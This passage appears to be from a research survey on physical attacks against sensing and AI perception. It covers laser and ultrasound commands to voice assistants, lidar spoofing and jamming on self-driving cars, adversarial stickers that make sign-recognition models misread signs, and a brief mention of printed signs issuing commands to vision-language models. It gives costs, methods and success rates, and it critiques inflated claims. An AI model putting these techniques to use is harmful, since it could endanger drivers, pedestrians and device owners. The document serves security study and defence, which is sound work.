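Phones and tablets add another hurdle because they try to recognise their owner's voice, but they checked only the wake word, such as "Hey Siri", not the command after it. The team trained an iPhone, an iPad and two phones from different makers on a woman's voice. For each device, they found a synthetic voice that passed among just 18 English voices on a text-to-speech website. They don't report how often this would work for other owners.

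### Four prices for one attack

Press reports put the cost of the attack at about $100, $400, $600 or $2,000. All four figures come from the researchers but cover different things.

| Price | What it included | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 | A cheap laser pointer and other parts, not itemised | An estimate given in an interview |
| Just under $400 | Laser pointer, $339 driver, amplifier | Control of a Google Home from 15 metres |
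| About $600 | The same, plus a $200 telephoto lens | Control of a Google Home from 110 metres |
| About $2,000 | Laser pointers, driver, amplifier | What the team said it had spent |

The middle two prices come from an itemised list on the team's website, Light Commands. The parts cost $381 to $385, depending on the pointer, or $581 to $585 with the lens. PC Gamer's *Researchers use lasers to launch Watch Dogs-style attacks against Alexa and Siri* gave the lower total and mentioned the lens as optional. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Use Lasers to Send Voice Commands to Phones, Smart Speakers* reported $600 with the lens. Tom's Guide's *Alexa and Google Assistant Speakers Open to Laser Hack Attacks* gave a range of $600 to $700, excluding the laptop.

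The lowest and highest prices come from an interview a year later, in Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System*. According to the article, the researchers had spent $2,000 on equipment but said the attack was possible for as little as $100 with a laser sold as a cat toy. The $1,500 laboratory driver probably accounts for most of the $2,000. The $100 version can't include even the $339 driver, and the article doesn't mention what would replace it. The lowest price for a setup with published test results is therefore a little under $400. None of the lists includes the telescope and geared tripod head from the bell-tower test, or the instruments the team used to discover the effect.

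Later work makes the $100 estimate more believable. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From One Form of Energy to Another*, controlled a laser from a smartphone's headphone socket. Their cheapest phone cost $68, the driver $11.80 and the laser $0.60, or about $80 in total. With this kind of equipment, they reported an average success rate of 96.1 percent at distances of up to 50 metres. However, they attacked acoustic sensing, in which a device emits high-pitched sound and uses the echoes to recognise gestures or monitor breathing. They did not test spoken commands, which would probably work too because phones play speech easily and the heating effect is stronger at lower frequencies.

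### Ultrasound and the cost of portability

Before the laser work, other teams had sent silent commands with ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, relied on the fact that a microphone's output is not perfectly proportional to its input. For an incoming signal *s*, the output is roughly

*A* × *s* + *B* × *s*²

where *A* and *B* are constants. The attacker transmits an ultrasonic tone whose strength follows the spoken command *m*, so that *s* = (1 + *m*) × cos(2π*ft*), where *f* is the tone's frequency. Squaring this produces some very high frequencies, which the device filters out, and a low-frequency part equal to *B* × (½ + *m* + ½*m*²). The middle term is the command, now at frequencies that the speech recognition system can use.

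The team used a laboratory signal generator and a wide-range ultrasonic speaker to test 16 types of device, from phones to an Audi. The maximum attack distance ranged from 2 cm to 175 cm, depending on the device. They then tried to make the equipment portable. A Samsung phone with its built-in speaker could control an Apple Watch, but only from 2 cm away. Adding an amplifier, an ultrasonic transmitter and a battery, which together cost less than $3, increased the range to 27 cm. The laboratory equipment had worked on the watch from 111 cm, with a command that was harder to recognise.

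Part of the problem was that each device responds best to particular frequencies. The laboratory generator could sweep through a wide range to find them, whereas the portable version could produce only a few. The team tried five frequencies with the phone's own speaker. Three worked, but two of those made an audible sound like crickets. Some evidence suggests that a suitable frequency carries over between phones of the same model. Two iPhone SEs responded to similar frequencies, although the attack worked from up to 30 cm away on one and 21 cm on the other.

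Zhang and colleagues meant the portable version for "walk-by" attacks, but the attacker would have to pass within about a foot of the device. Street noise would make the attack harder still. Even with the laboratory transmitter, the watch recognised a command to turn on airplane mode only 30 percent of the time in simulated street noise, compared with every time in simulated office noise.

More power does not solve the range problem by itself. Loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones, so a powerful ultrasonic speaker starts to speak the secret command aloud. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, got around this with an array of 61 small speakers. They divided the command into frequency bands and played each band through different speakers, so that no speaker leaked intelligible words. To keep the combined leakage inaudible, they chose the boundaries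 between bands that gave

max min [*T*(*f*) − *L*(*f*)]

*T*(*f*) is the quietest sound a person can hear at frequency *f*, and *L*(*f*) is the total leakage at that frequency. Taking the minimum over all frequencies and the maximum over all possible boundaries makes the safety margin as large as possible at the frequency where people are most likely to notice the leakage.

The array reached about 25 feet (7.6 metres) and needed a custom-made amplifier and a laboratory waveform generator. This equipment fits the threat model of Roy and colleagues, who assumed an attacker who is "resourceful in terms of hardware and energy", perhaps with the array in a parked car or on a balcony. The attack failed when doors and windows were closed, so the attacker would also have to find a speaker near an open window.

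| Equipment | Longest reported range |
|---|---|
| Phone with its own speaker (ultrasound) | 2 cm |
| Phone with under $3 of added parts (ultrasound) | 27 cm |
| Laboratory transmitter (ultrasound) | 1.75 metres |
| Array of 61 speakers (ultrasound) | About 7.6 metres |
| Laser pointer and $300 driver | 15 metres |
| The same with a telephoto lens | 110 metres, the end of the corridor |

These distances are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different targets and different definitions of success. With the array, half of the wake words worked at an average distance of 24 feet, but a 50 percent success rate would almost never pass the laser study's test. If both teams had used the same definition, the laser's advantage would probably be even larger.

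The ultrasound attack lost much of its range with cheaper equipment because the expensive parts had supplied the power and the choice of frequencies. In the laser attack, the expensive part was the driver, but range depended mostly on the lens and the aim. A $200 camera lens increased the range of the cheap laser setup sevenfold.

### Manufacturers' responses and newer devices

Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla and others about the laser attack before publishing it. Google and Amazon initially said they were reviewing the research, and Apple declined to comment, according to Android Central's *Hackers can control your Google Home or Amazon Echo*.

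Within a year, Amazon had changed Alexa's software to stop attackers from guessing a PIN by trying every combination, one of the researchers told Dark Reading. This makes a successful attack less harmful, but the microphone still responds to light. Newer devices also had a cover over the microphone, which makes it harder to find and hit. The researchers didn't know whether the manufacturers had added it because of their work.

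Rampazzi and Cyr planned to demonstrate the attack on a third-generation Amazon Echo at Black Hat Europe in December 2020, but had not yet been able to test the fourth generation. Their conference slides, *Light Commands*, listed stronger authentication and limits on PIN guessing among the changes since 2019. On the next slide, headed "Still vulnerable!", they wrote that many connected products still carried out commands without a security check, and that hitting one microphone was still enough for the attack to work. All 17 devices in the original study had several microphones, and none of them rejected a command that only one had picked up.

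A device could detect a laser by comparing the signals from its microphones, since real speech reaches all of them, although a wide beam might defeat this by lighting them all at once. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) describes another defense, which looks for traces that the laser leaves in the recorded signal. Cyr and colleagues recommend hardware changes: structures that block light but let sound through, a better coating over the chip, and simple light or temperature sensors to detect an attack. Their 2025 experiments used bare microphones, so it's less clear how a current smart speaker would fare with its cover on and its software up to date.

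## False objects for a car's laser scanner

Many self-driving cars find obstacles with lidar, a sensor that fires pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. An attacker who fires pulses back can make a lidar report an object that isn't there or miss a real one. Researchers demonstrated this in 2015 and put the cost below $60. Stated costs have risen since then, and the choice of sensor has turned out to matter at least as much as the choice of tools.

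### How a false return works

A lidar calculates the distance *l* to an object from the time Δ*t* between firing a pulse and receiving its echo:

*l* = *c* × Δ*t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light. An echo that takes 200 nanoseconds (ns) comes from 30 metres away, and a timing error of 1 ns shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. The lidar also records which way it was pointing, so each echo gives a point in three dimensions. Software then searches the resulting "point cloud" for cars and pedestrians.

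After each pulse, the lidar waits for an echo for about 667 ns if its range is 100 metres. If an attacker's pulse arrives in that time and is stronger than the real echo, the lidar records the wrong distance. This moves the point nearer or farther, but never sideways. To create an object, the attacker arranges enough points in the shape of, say, the back of a car. To hide a real object, the attacker scatters its points or moves them very close to the sensor, because most lidars ignore anything within a minimum distance.

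An attacker who waits for a pulse and sends it back can only create objects farther away than the attacker is, because any delay adds distance. To make a fake car appear closer than that, the attacker has to predict the lidar's next pulse and time the reply to it. This works only if the lidar fires on a predictable schedule.

### Early attacks on stationary sensors

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues described an attack on an Ibeo LUX 3, a lidar for cars, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They wrote that they had used only "commodity hardware (below 60 US$)". The light detector cost 65 cents and the laser $43.25. But they also needed two laboratory pulse generators to control where the fake objects appeared, and they used an oscilloscope. They gave no prices for these instruments, so the $60 figure applies only to somebody who already has a lab.

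The lidar stood indoors, facing a wall one metre away. The team made copies of the wall appear 40, 50 and 70 metres away, and the lidar's own tracking software listed them as large unknown objects or sometimes as cars. The team could not create anything closer than 20 metres and attributed this to a 64 ns delay in its cables and circuits, though by the formula above that delay accounts for only about 10 metres.

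The team did not test the attack's range or try it on a vehicle, but TechSpot reported that the kit could fool cars from up to 330 feet. That figure probably comes from the laser's nominal range of 100 metres. Petit also overstated the result. He said he could put the echoes of a fake car "at any location I want", according to Middlebury's *Researchers dazzle self-driving cars with laser beams* (2015).

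In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) made a lidar detect fake points between itself and their equipment, which was 12 metres away. The lidar was a Velodyne VLP-16, then its maker's latest model, which fired at fixed intervals. They priced the other parts at about $320 but gave no price for the laboratory function generator they used, which produces precisely timed electrical signals.

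The researchers produced at most ten fake points in the lidar's data. They calculated that ten points could span the width of a car 55 metres away, but they didn't test whether any driving software would detect a car there. They also hid a metal plate about 40 cm across by dazzling the lidar with a $350 laser.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to fool both the sensor and Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving software system. They found that Apollo's machine-learning model made spoofing difficult, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). They therefore computed patterns of points that exploited the model's weaknesses, and reported a 75 percent success rate. The fake obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of the car, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging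 Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

The hardware could inject about 60 points into a VLP-16, but the car's dangerous reactions happened in Baidu's simulator. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number to 200, again on a VLP-16. Both studies assumed that an attacker could place every point where the computed pattern required it, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

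### Nine sensors instead of one

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, tested that assumption on nine lidars, three from the first generation and six newer ones. Earlier teams had attacked almost only the VLP-16, which had become the default target after the 2017 study.

They first improved the equipment, using a carefully adjusted lens to keep the laser beam from spreading and better electronics to make the timing more accurate. They could then inject more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16, compared with about 4,000 for the best earlier attack. Faking a convincing car just ahead takes only about 2,000 points, so an attacker no longer had to exploit any weakness in the AI model. The points landed within about 10 cm of their intended positions in a single scan, but the whole shape jumped by about 35 cm between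 scans.

Some of the attack's apparent limits came from the researchers' equipment. An earlier team injected almost 4,000 false points indoors but fewer than 1,000 at ten metres outdoors, and blamed daylight for the drop. Sato and colleagues injected 6,514 points at ten metres in daylight, and suspected that the earlier team had focused its beam badly.

The assumption about placing points was therefore right for the VLP-16, but it failed for every other sensor on which the team measured injection. The VLP-32c, a slightly newer model from the same maker, fires two lasers at once, so fake points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars prevent the attacker from predicting their pulses in one of two ways:

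- **Timing randomisation** varies the interval between pulses. If the attacker's guess is wrong by 100 ns, the point lands 15 metres from where it should.
- **Pulse fingerprinting** lets a lidar recognise its own light. It appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and to reject echoes with the wrong gap.

Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. The features also made the best existing method of hiding objects useless on the newer sensors, because it too relied on predicting pulses.

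The team found that a cruder method, "high-frequency removal", also worked. The attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, so that one arrives whenever the lidar is detecting reflections. The attacker can't choose where the false points appear, but scattering them at random is enough to destroy an object's shape.

| Sensor (year) | Relevant feature | Attacker can choose the shape | Points removed by high-frequency attack | Simulated collisions |
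|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | None | Yes | 5,358 | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c (2017) | Paired lasers | No | 8,778 | 10 of 10 |
| L515 (2019) | Random timing | No | About 206,000 | Not tested |
| OS1-32 (2019) | Random timing, rare wavelength | No | 28 | Not tested |
| Horizon (2020) | Random timing | No | About 19,200 | Not tested |
| XT32 (2020) | Fingerprinting | No | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| Helios (2021) | Random timing | No | 4,108 | 10 of 10 |

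The sensors collect different numbers of points, so the totals are only roughly comparable. The collision results are for attacks that began when the car was 20 metres from the obstacle.

The OS1-32 resisted the attack because it uses light of an unusual wavelength, and sufficiently powerful lasers of that wavelength were not generally on sale to individuals. This is a rare case in which the lack of a commodity part protected a device, and the protection would disappear if more lidars used that wavelength and created a market for the lasers. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength, but it has no filter to block other light, so the ordinary laser worked on it.

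In its best physical test, the team hid five real cars from Apollo's detection model for more than ten seconds, with everything standing still. The collisions in the table come from a simulator, in which Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car while the team applied the removal rates it had measured on the real sensors. Whether the simulated car crashed depended heavily on when the attack began. When it began only 10 metres from the obstacle, the car nearly always stopped safely.

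To estimate whether fake cars would still fool detection models on the newer sensors, the team also ran simulations that added them to recorded street scenes, with errors based on its measurements. The fake cars fooled five models in 80 to 100 percent of cases without timing randomisation, which lowered the averages to between 16 and 34 percent when it was used.

But the result depended on the data used to train the model. Across versions of one model trained on five datasets, average success with randomised timing ranged from 10 to 100 percent. The most easily fooled version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so even a badly scattered fake could fool it. The same sensitivity made it harder to hide real cars from that version. Two cars with the same lidar could therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

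Fingerprinting was much better at protecting real objects than at rejecting fake ones. In simulations at the strength found in the XT32, it reduced the success of removal attacks by 63 percent on average, but that of injection attacks by only 3 percent. Stronger fingerprints are hard to build because eye-safety rules cap the laser's power. If a lidar sends *N* pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/*N* of the power, and the range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of what one pulse would give. Doubling the number of pulses would cut the range by about 30 percent.

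### Tests on moving vehicles

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside system that attacked a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. The earlier physical attacks surveyed in the paper had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. The system used an infrared camera to find the car's lidar by its laser light, and a motor to keep the attacking lasers pointed at it.

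The researchers put the cost of the system at $2,300, but running it also required a $6,700 function generator, $3,000 of power supplies and a $1,700 laptop, for a total of $13,700. They said that, with some engineering effort, a device costing $200 to $400 could replace the function generator and cut the total to a little over $7,000, but they did not demonstrate this version.

The $60 figure left out the laboratory instruments, so the prices don't show that the attack became over 200 times more expensive in ten years. Researchers first used expensive equipment for the laser attack on voice assistants and later used cheap equipment, whereas the lidar researchers started with a low price and needed more equipment as their tests became more realistic. Under ENISA's smartcard rules, each item in the 2025 system would still count as standard equipment, but the whole system would probably count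 as specialised if evaluators treated it as one workstation.

The strongest result was against the Livox Horizon, a newer sensor with randomised timing. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian with a success rate of at least 96 percent until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers gave as the braking distance at that speed. The pedestrian stood beside the lane for safety.

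They also developed an attack that gets around fingerprinting. It fires the laser much faster, but only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser has time to cool. The attacker needs some knowledge of the sensor's scanning pattern. In a stationary outdoor test, the attack hid a real car from the XT32 with a 98 percent success rate. In the earlier study, fingerprinting on the same sensor had prevented every simulated collision.

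The evidence for this method is weaker on a moving car. The team used another sensor with fingerprinting, the Hesai AT128, and reported 100 percent success at 60 km/h when the car was more than 40 metres from the pedestrian. Success fell to 50 percent between 20 and 30 metres, but the software detected the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time at that distance even with no attack. The attack therefore seems to have made little or no difference at close range, where detection matters most.

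A person was driving in the high-speed tests. To see how a self-driving system would react, the team used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h and stopped for a wall that wasn't there at up to 15 km/h. This is good evidence that a false reading can control a real vehicle, but the vehicle had a VLP-32c, one of the older sensors. No test combined a newer sensor, high speed and a self-driving car.

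Other sensors could also prevent a crash. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), whether hiding an object causes a collision depends on whether the car relies mainly on lidar and whether the attack is sustained at close range. The 2025 team accepted that cameras and radar might help, but thought they were far from a sufficient defence because highly automated cars depend so heavily on lidar.

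The car could also detect the attack, because randomly scattered points don't look like a normal scene, and slow down. But detecting the jamming would not locate the pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the jammed points as nearly random noise, without the structure needed to recover the scene. It proposes using the full light signal that reaches the sensor instead.

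Some recent attacks make the car misjudge its own position instead of adding or hiding objects. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, for three popular positioning methods in tests on ground vehicles. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to cities and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks had often failed because there were many landmarks. Their real-world test still used a VLP-16.

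The cheapest equipment is probably an ordinary mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using one to create false readings. A mirror reflects the lidar's own pulse, so timing randomisation and fingerprinting shouldn't help. The experiments covered only one family of spinning lidars, at low speed and in dry weather, so it's too early to say how serious the attack is.

### What an attack on an old sensor proves

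For fake objects with a chosen shape, the evidence supports the sceptical view that a cheap attack on a VLP-16 shows only that researchers can fool a sensor popular with researchers. The attack worked on one of the seven models on which Sato and colleagues measured injection, and the price of the equipment was irrelevant to the other six. A better function generator can time a pulse more precisely, but it can't predict random intervals between the scanner's pulses.

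The 2025 team said it tested injection on an older sensor model because old sensors stay in service, and it called this the worst case. The reason is plausible, since vehicles and robots last for years, but the team gave no figures for how many still use such sensors. It's therefore hard to know whether the attack threatens many vehicles or a handful of old prototypes.

A first demonstration doesn't have to cover every model. The VLP-16 was current in 2017, and studying it led Shin and colleagues to recommend small random changes in pulse timing as the most cost-effective defence against closer fake points. Petit and colleagues had suggested something similar two years earlier, and the comparison of nine sensors later showed that they were right. This reasoning doesn't justify studies that kept using the VLP-16 after lidars with randomised timing came out in 2019, especially those that drew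 conclusions about self-driving cars in general.

The objection is much weaker against attacks that hide objects. These attacks worked on several newer sensors, using a similar laser and without needing to predict the pulses. In one case, the attack worked on a car moving at 60 km/h. Here the older tests had pointed to a weakness that persisted in newer sensors, although the original method had to change.

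Sato and colleagues tested nine sensors, but these did not include some of the most important ones. They could not test the lidars in Waymo's robotaxis because Waymo doesn't sell them, and budget and supply ruled out others. The 2025 team warned companies that use lidar in highly automated cars before publishing, and acknowledged that robotaxis might have their own countermeasures.

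## Stickers on traffic signs and the cars people drive

Many cars have a camera that reads traffic signs and shows the speed limit on the dashboard. Some cars also use the reading to set their speed. An attacker may be able to fool such a camera with a printed sticker on the sign, without a laser or any other electronics.

The sticker turns the sign into an adversarial example, an input altered to make an AI model misread it. The attacker usually uses a computer to search for a pattern that exploits whatever the model has learned to rely on, which is often different from what people rely on. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, generated pictures that each lacked one feature of a stop sign. When the missing feature was the word "STOP", people recognised only 19 percent of the pictures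 as stop signs, but a detection model still recognised 82 percent.

A sheet of paper or a strip of tape costs almost nothing, while the equipment for the laser attacks costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. A sticker also needs no power, aiming or timing, and once it is up, it is in view of every passing car.

### The stop-sign experiment

The best-known sticker attack made a model read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a pattern that would survive changes in distance and angle, since a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Their method searches for the alteration *d* that makes this sum as small as possible:

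*λ* × size(*d*) + *N*(*d*) + average of *J*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*)

The first term keeps the alteration *d* small, and *λ* sets the weight of that term. *N* is larger when the colours are harder to print accurately. In the last term, *f*(*x* + *d*) is the model's output for a picture *x* with the alteration added, and *J* measures how far that output is from *y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The average covers photographs of the sign from many positions and artificial changes, such as different brightness. The team also confined the alteration to patches that looked like graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore.

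The team built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common American signs. GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, except for stop signs, which were American because the team had no German ones to put stickers on. The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed the signs with a smartphone while driving towards them at up to 20 mph, and ran every tenth frame through the classifier.

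| Alteration | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 67% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier gave the intended wrong answer and had identified the clean sign correctly under the same conditions. This is a good rule because it excludes errors the model would have made anyway. But some of the successes behind the 100 percent figure for the abstract stickers were narrow. From one position, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 37 percent and "stop" 31 percent.

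The experiment also gave the attacker a lot of help. The team had full access to the classifiers and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it properly. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the abstract stickers caused the intended misclassification 70 percent of the time on LISA-CNN and 60 percent on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still failed to recognize the stop sign in 90 and 100 percent of cases, respectively, which would still be dangerous. But the car only carried the phone, and the experiment did not test the car's own systems.

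A real car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, which takes a detector, not just a classifier. Eykholt's team gave its data to critics, who then published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites that paper as evidence that the best detectors of the time resisted the attack. Soon after the 2017 paper, Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method had fooled a detector called YOLO.

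### From a webcam to a Tesla

Within two years, researchers were testing attacks on cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. The researchers designed the signs without access to the system's model, and wrote that no one had previously demonstrated a successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system.

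McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives a fuller account of how such an attack develops. The security company spent 18 months on the project. Its researchers first repeated the academic work on stop signs with a webcam and their own classifier, then switched to speed limit signs because cars at the time didn't act on stop signs. The classifier still read a sign correctly when they covered part of it or placed stickers at random, so they had to compute where the stickers should go.

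They then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph almost immediately. The researchers removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and the dashboard still showed 85 when they were down to one two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

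In one test the cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before the car reached that speed. This seemed possible only with the first version of the feature, when the driver switched it on by double-tapping a lever. Even so, the acceleration is stronger evidence of danger than a wrong number on a dashboard.

The tape attack shows that finding a vulnerability can take far more effort than exploiting it. A professional team spent many months finding this one, but anyone with a roll of tape could repeat the result in under a minute. Understanding the final version also takes hardly any knowledge of machine learning, since the tape makes the 3 look more like an 8.

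The attack also failed on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee called its testing "very limited". As with lidar, a result on an older generation did not carry over to the newer one. Many Teslas still had the older camera, so the finding mattered to their owners. Mobileye replied in Fortune (2020) that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. A map could help a car reject an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road, but the 2016 Teslas accepted it.

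### Testing several brands

Tests on one camera system cannot show whether sticker attacks work on cars in general. Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, therefore tested published attacks on several commercial systems and presented the results at the NDSS conference in 2025. UC Irvine (2025) describes the study as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The team chose three attack designs as the most representative, and together these covered both possible aims, hiding a real sign and making the car detect one that isn't there.

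Some of the attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, which is good evidence that sticker attacks are more than a laboratory curiosity. But the attacks generally did not carry over from one system to another, and the overall success rate was much lower than the team had expected from earlier papers.

One plausible reason is that a computed pattern can fit the model it was designed on too closely. Ma and colleagues tested an older attack pattern on eight detection models in simulation. It succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on the model its designers had used, 20.4 percent on one other, and less than 7 percent on the remaining six. A carmaker's model is usually secret, so an attacker has to design the sticker on a substitute and hope that it also works on the car's model.

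Wang told the university that a computer with a graphics card, a colour printer and some free software "are all someone would need" to foil these systems. This fairly describes what it takes to make a sticker, though the study's results show that many stickers fail, and those cost as much to make as the ones that work. Cheap tools make the attack affordable to try, but only a test on the car can show whether it works.

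The announcement overstates the study in other ways. It says researchers had shown "for the first time" that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, but the 2019 and 2020 tests had already fooled commercial systems. It also quotes a co-author on the number of rides in Waymo's robotaxis, although the study evaluated consumer vehicles.

A sticker attack with a low average success rate across car models isn't necessarily low-risk. Many cars pass a sign on a public road, so an attack that always works on one popular model and never on any other could still affect many drivers. An attacker with a particular victim in mind, however, needs to know what the victim drives and have a sticker that works on it.

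### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues suspected that another major reason for the low success rates was "spatial memorization", a design they found in many commercial systems. Once the car recognises a sign, it stores the sign and its location, even if the camera fails to recognise it in later frames. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to keep fooling the camera for the whole approach, while one who wants to create a false sign may need to fool it only briefly.

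A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the camera takes *n* frames as the car approaches, the attack fools it in a share *p* of them, and one recognition is enough for the car to remember the sign. If the frames are independent, the attack hides a real sign with probability *pⁿ* and creates a false one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For 20 frames, the results are:

| Share of frames fooled | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of creating a false sign |
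|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 0 | 64% |
| 15% | Almost 0 | 96% |
| 50% | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| 85% | 4% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 36% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

Frames from a real drive are not independent, because one bad angle or patch of glare can affect several in a row, and a car may require more than one recognition. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, but its direction is clear. Wang said that memory made hiding a sign harder but made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

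This makes the older results look less impressive. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify a sample of frames and take a majority vote, so fooling 84.8 percent of them would easily be enough. But a car that remembers signs could register the stop sign after a single correct reading among the other 15.2 percent.

Memory also makes experiments harder to run. If a false sign from the previous run is still in the car's memory, the car may display it again whether or not the sticker works the second time. In their tests on cars, Ma and colleagues followed a protocol from Wang's study, driving the car away after each run and checking that its memory had cleared.

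### False signs that did carry over

Those tests partly contradict the account so far. Ma and colleagues, who include Wang and one of his co-authors, used an AI image generator to design pictures that a car would detect as a traffic sign but most people would not. One was a stop sign with a ghost painted on it in place of the word. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, without touching a real sign.

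The team printed its designs as 60 cm square posters and drove cars from two leading brands past them, ten times for each combination of sign and position. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. In 97 percent of runs, the car showed the false sign, which was either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

The team had designed the patterns on an open model, so the result is evidence that a sticker can transfer to a commercial system whose inner workings the team had not seen. The team tested only false signs, which a car's memory makes easier to pass off, and did not try to hide real ones. The percentage is probably based on a few dozen drives. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two systems may not be typical, and they withheld the names of the brands. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs at all, so the most famous attack in this field, which targets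 those signs, would have had no effect on it.

The result also covers only what the display showed. To find out whether a car would brake, the team used a simulator. The simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten trials but never for the older patterns. The main reason seems to have been range. The detector recognised the new pattern from as far as 30 metres away but an older one only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react.

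Outdoor tests with a separate camera also show why it is important to count whole drives rather than single frames. At night, the detection model detected a stop sign in only 47.8 percent of frames. Ma and colleagues argue that a car with memory would still be fooled every time, which fits the calculation above.

People might notice the posters. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent took the designs for the real sign, which the attacker wants to avoid, and only 41 percent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. These results don't show whether a driver would look twice at a poster.

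The posters were harder to defend against than to print. One defence reduced the attack's success rate to 44 percent, but the model then detected only 4 percent of genuine signs. Another preserved 97 percent of genuine detections but let 83 percent of the attacks through. Ma and colleagues think that models should pay more attention to the text on signs, as people do.

### Costs that the sticker doesn't show

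The price of paper and ink does not include the work of designing the pattern. Ma and colleagues needed 27 minutes per pattern on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, while two older methods took 47 and 63 minutes. Renting such a card for an hour is cheap, so computing power is no longer much of an obstacle.

Knowledge is a bigger obstacle. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that an attacker could get a close approximation of a car's model by reverse engineering, which would be a substantial project. An attacker can avoid this by designing the attack on an open model, but still has to choose a suitable one and often retrain it. Ma and colleagues retrained theirs to recognise Chinese speed limits. They also tried to rebuild an older attack from its published description and found that key details were missing, so even specialists can't always reproduce an attack from a paper.

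McAfee used employees' Teslas for its tests, including one owned by a member of the research team. Comparing brands takes several vehicles, a safe place to drive them and many runs. A criminal could perhaps rent one car for a weekend, but would not know whether the sticker worked on that car without a test.

These costs may explain why many researchers still attack stand-ins for the systems in real cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an attack that places stickers along the edges of signs. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper and tested the attack mainly on GTSRB-CNN, a traffic-sign classifier. The attack succeeded less often at greater distances, but the signs were also much smaller than real ones.

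*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reused the method of Eykholt and colleagues and put two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign. Four research classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 photographs, and in 4 of 16 with a new defence. The researchers had computed the bars using other models, so an attacker with access to a defended classifier might do better. They took every photograph from less than five metres away, which a car at 35 mph covers in about 0.3 seconds.

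Newer driving systems may be vulnerable to an even simpler attack. The Drive reported on research that used a printed sign to give written commands to AI models that handle both images and text. The publication said this was not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet, but that carmakers should prepare for it as they adopt such models.

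## Reading secrets and model weights off a chip

Attackers who design stickers usually have to work on a substitute model, because carmakers keep their own models secret. An attacker who copied the real model from a car's computer would not need a substitute, and a competitor could use the copy to avoid the cost of training its own. The most valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training.

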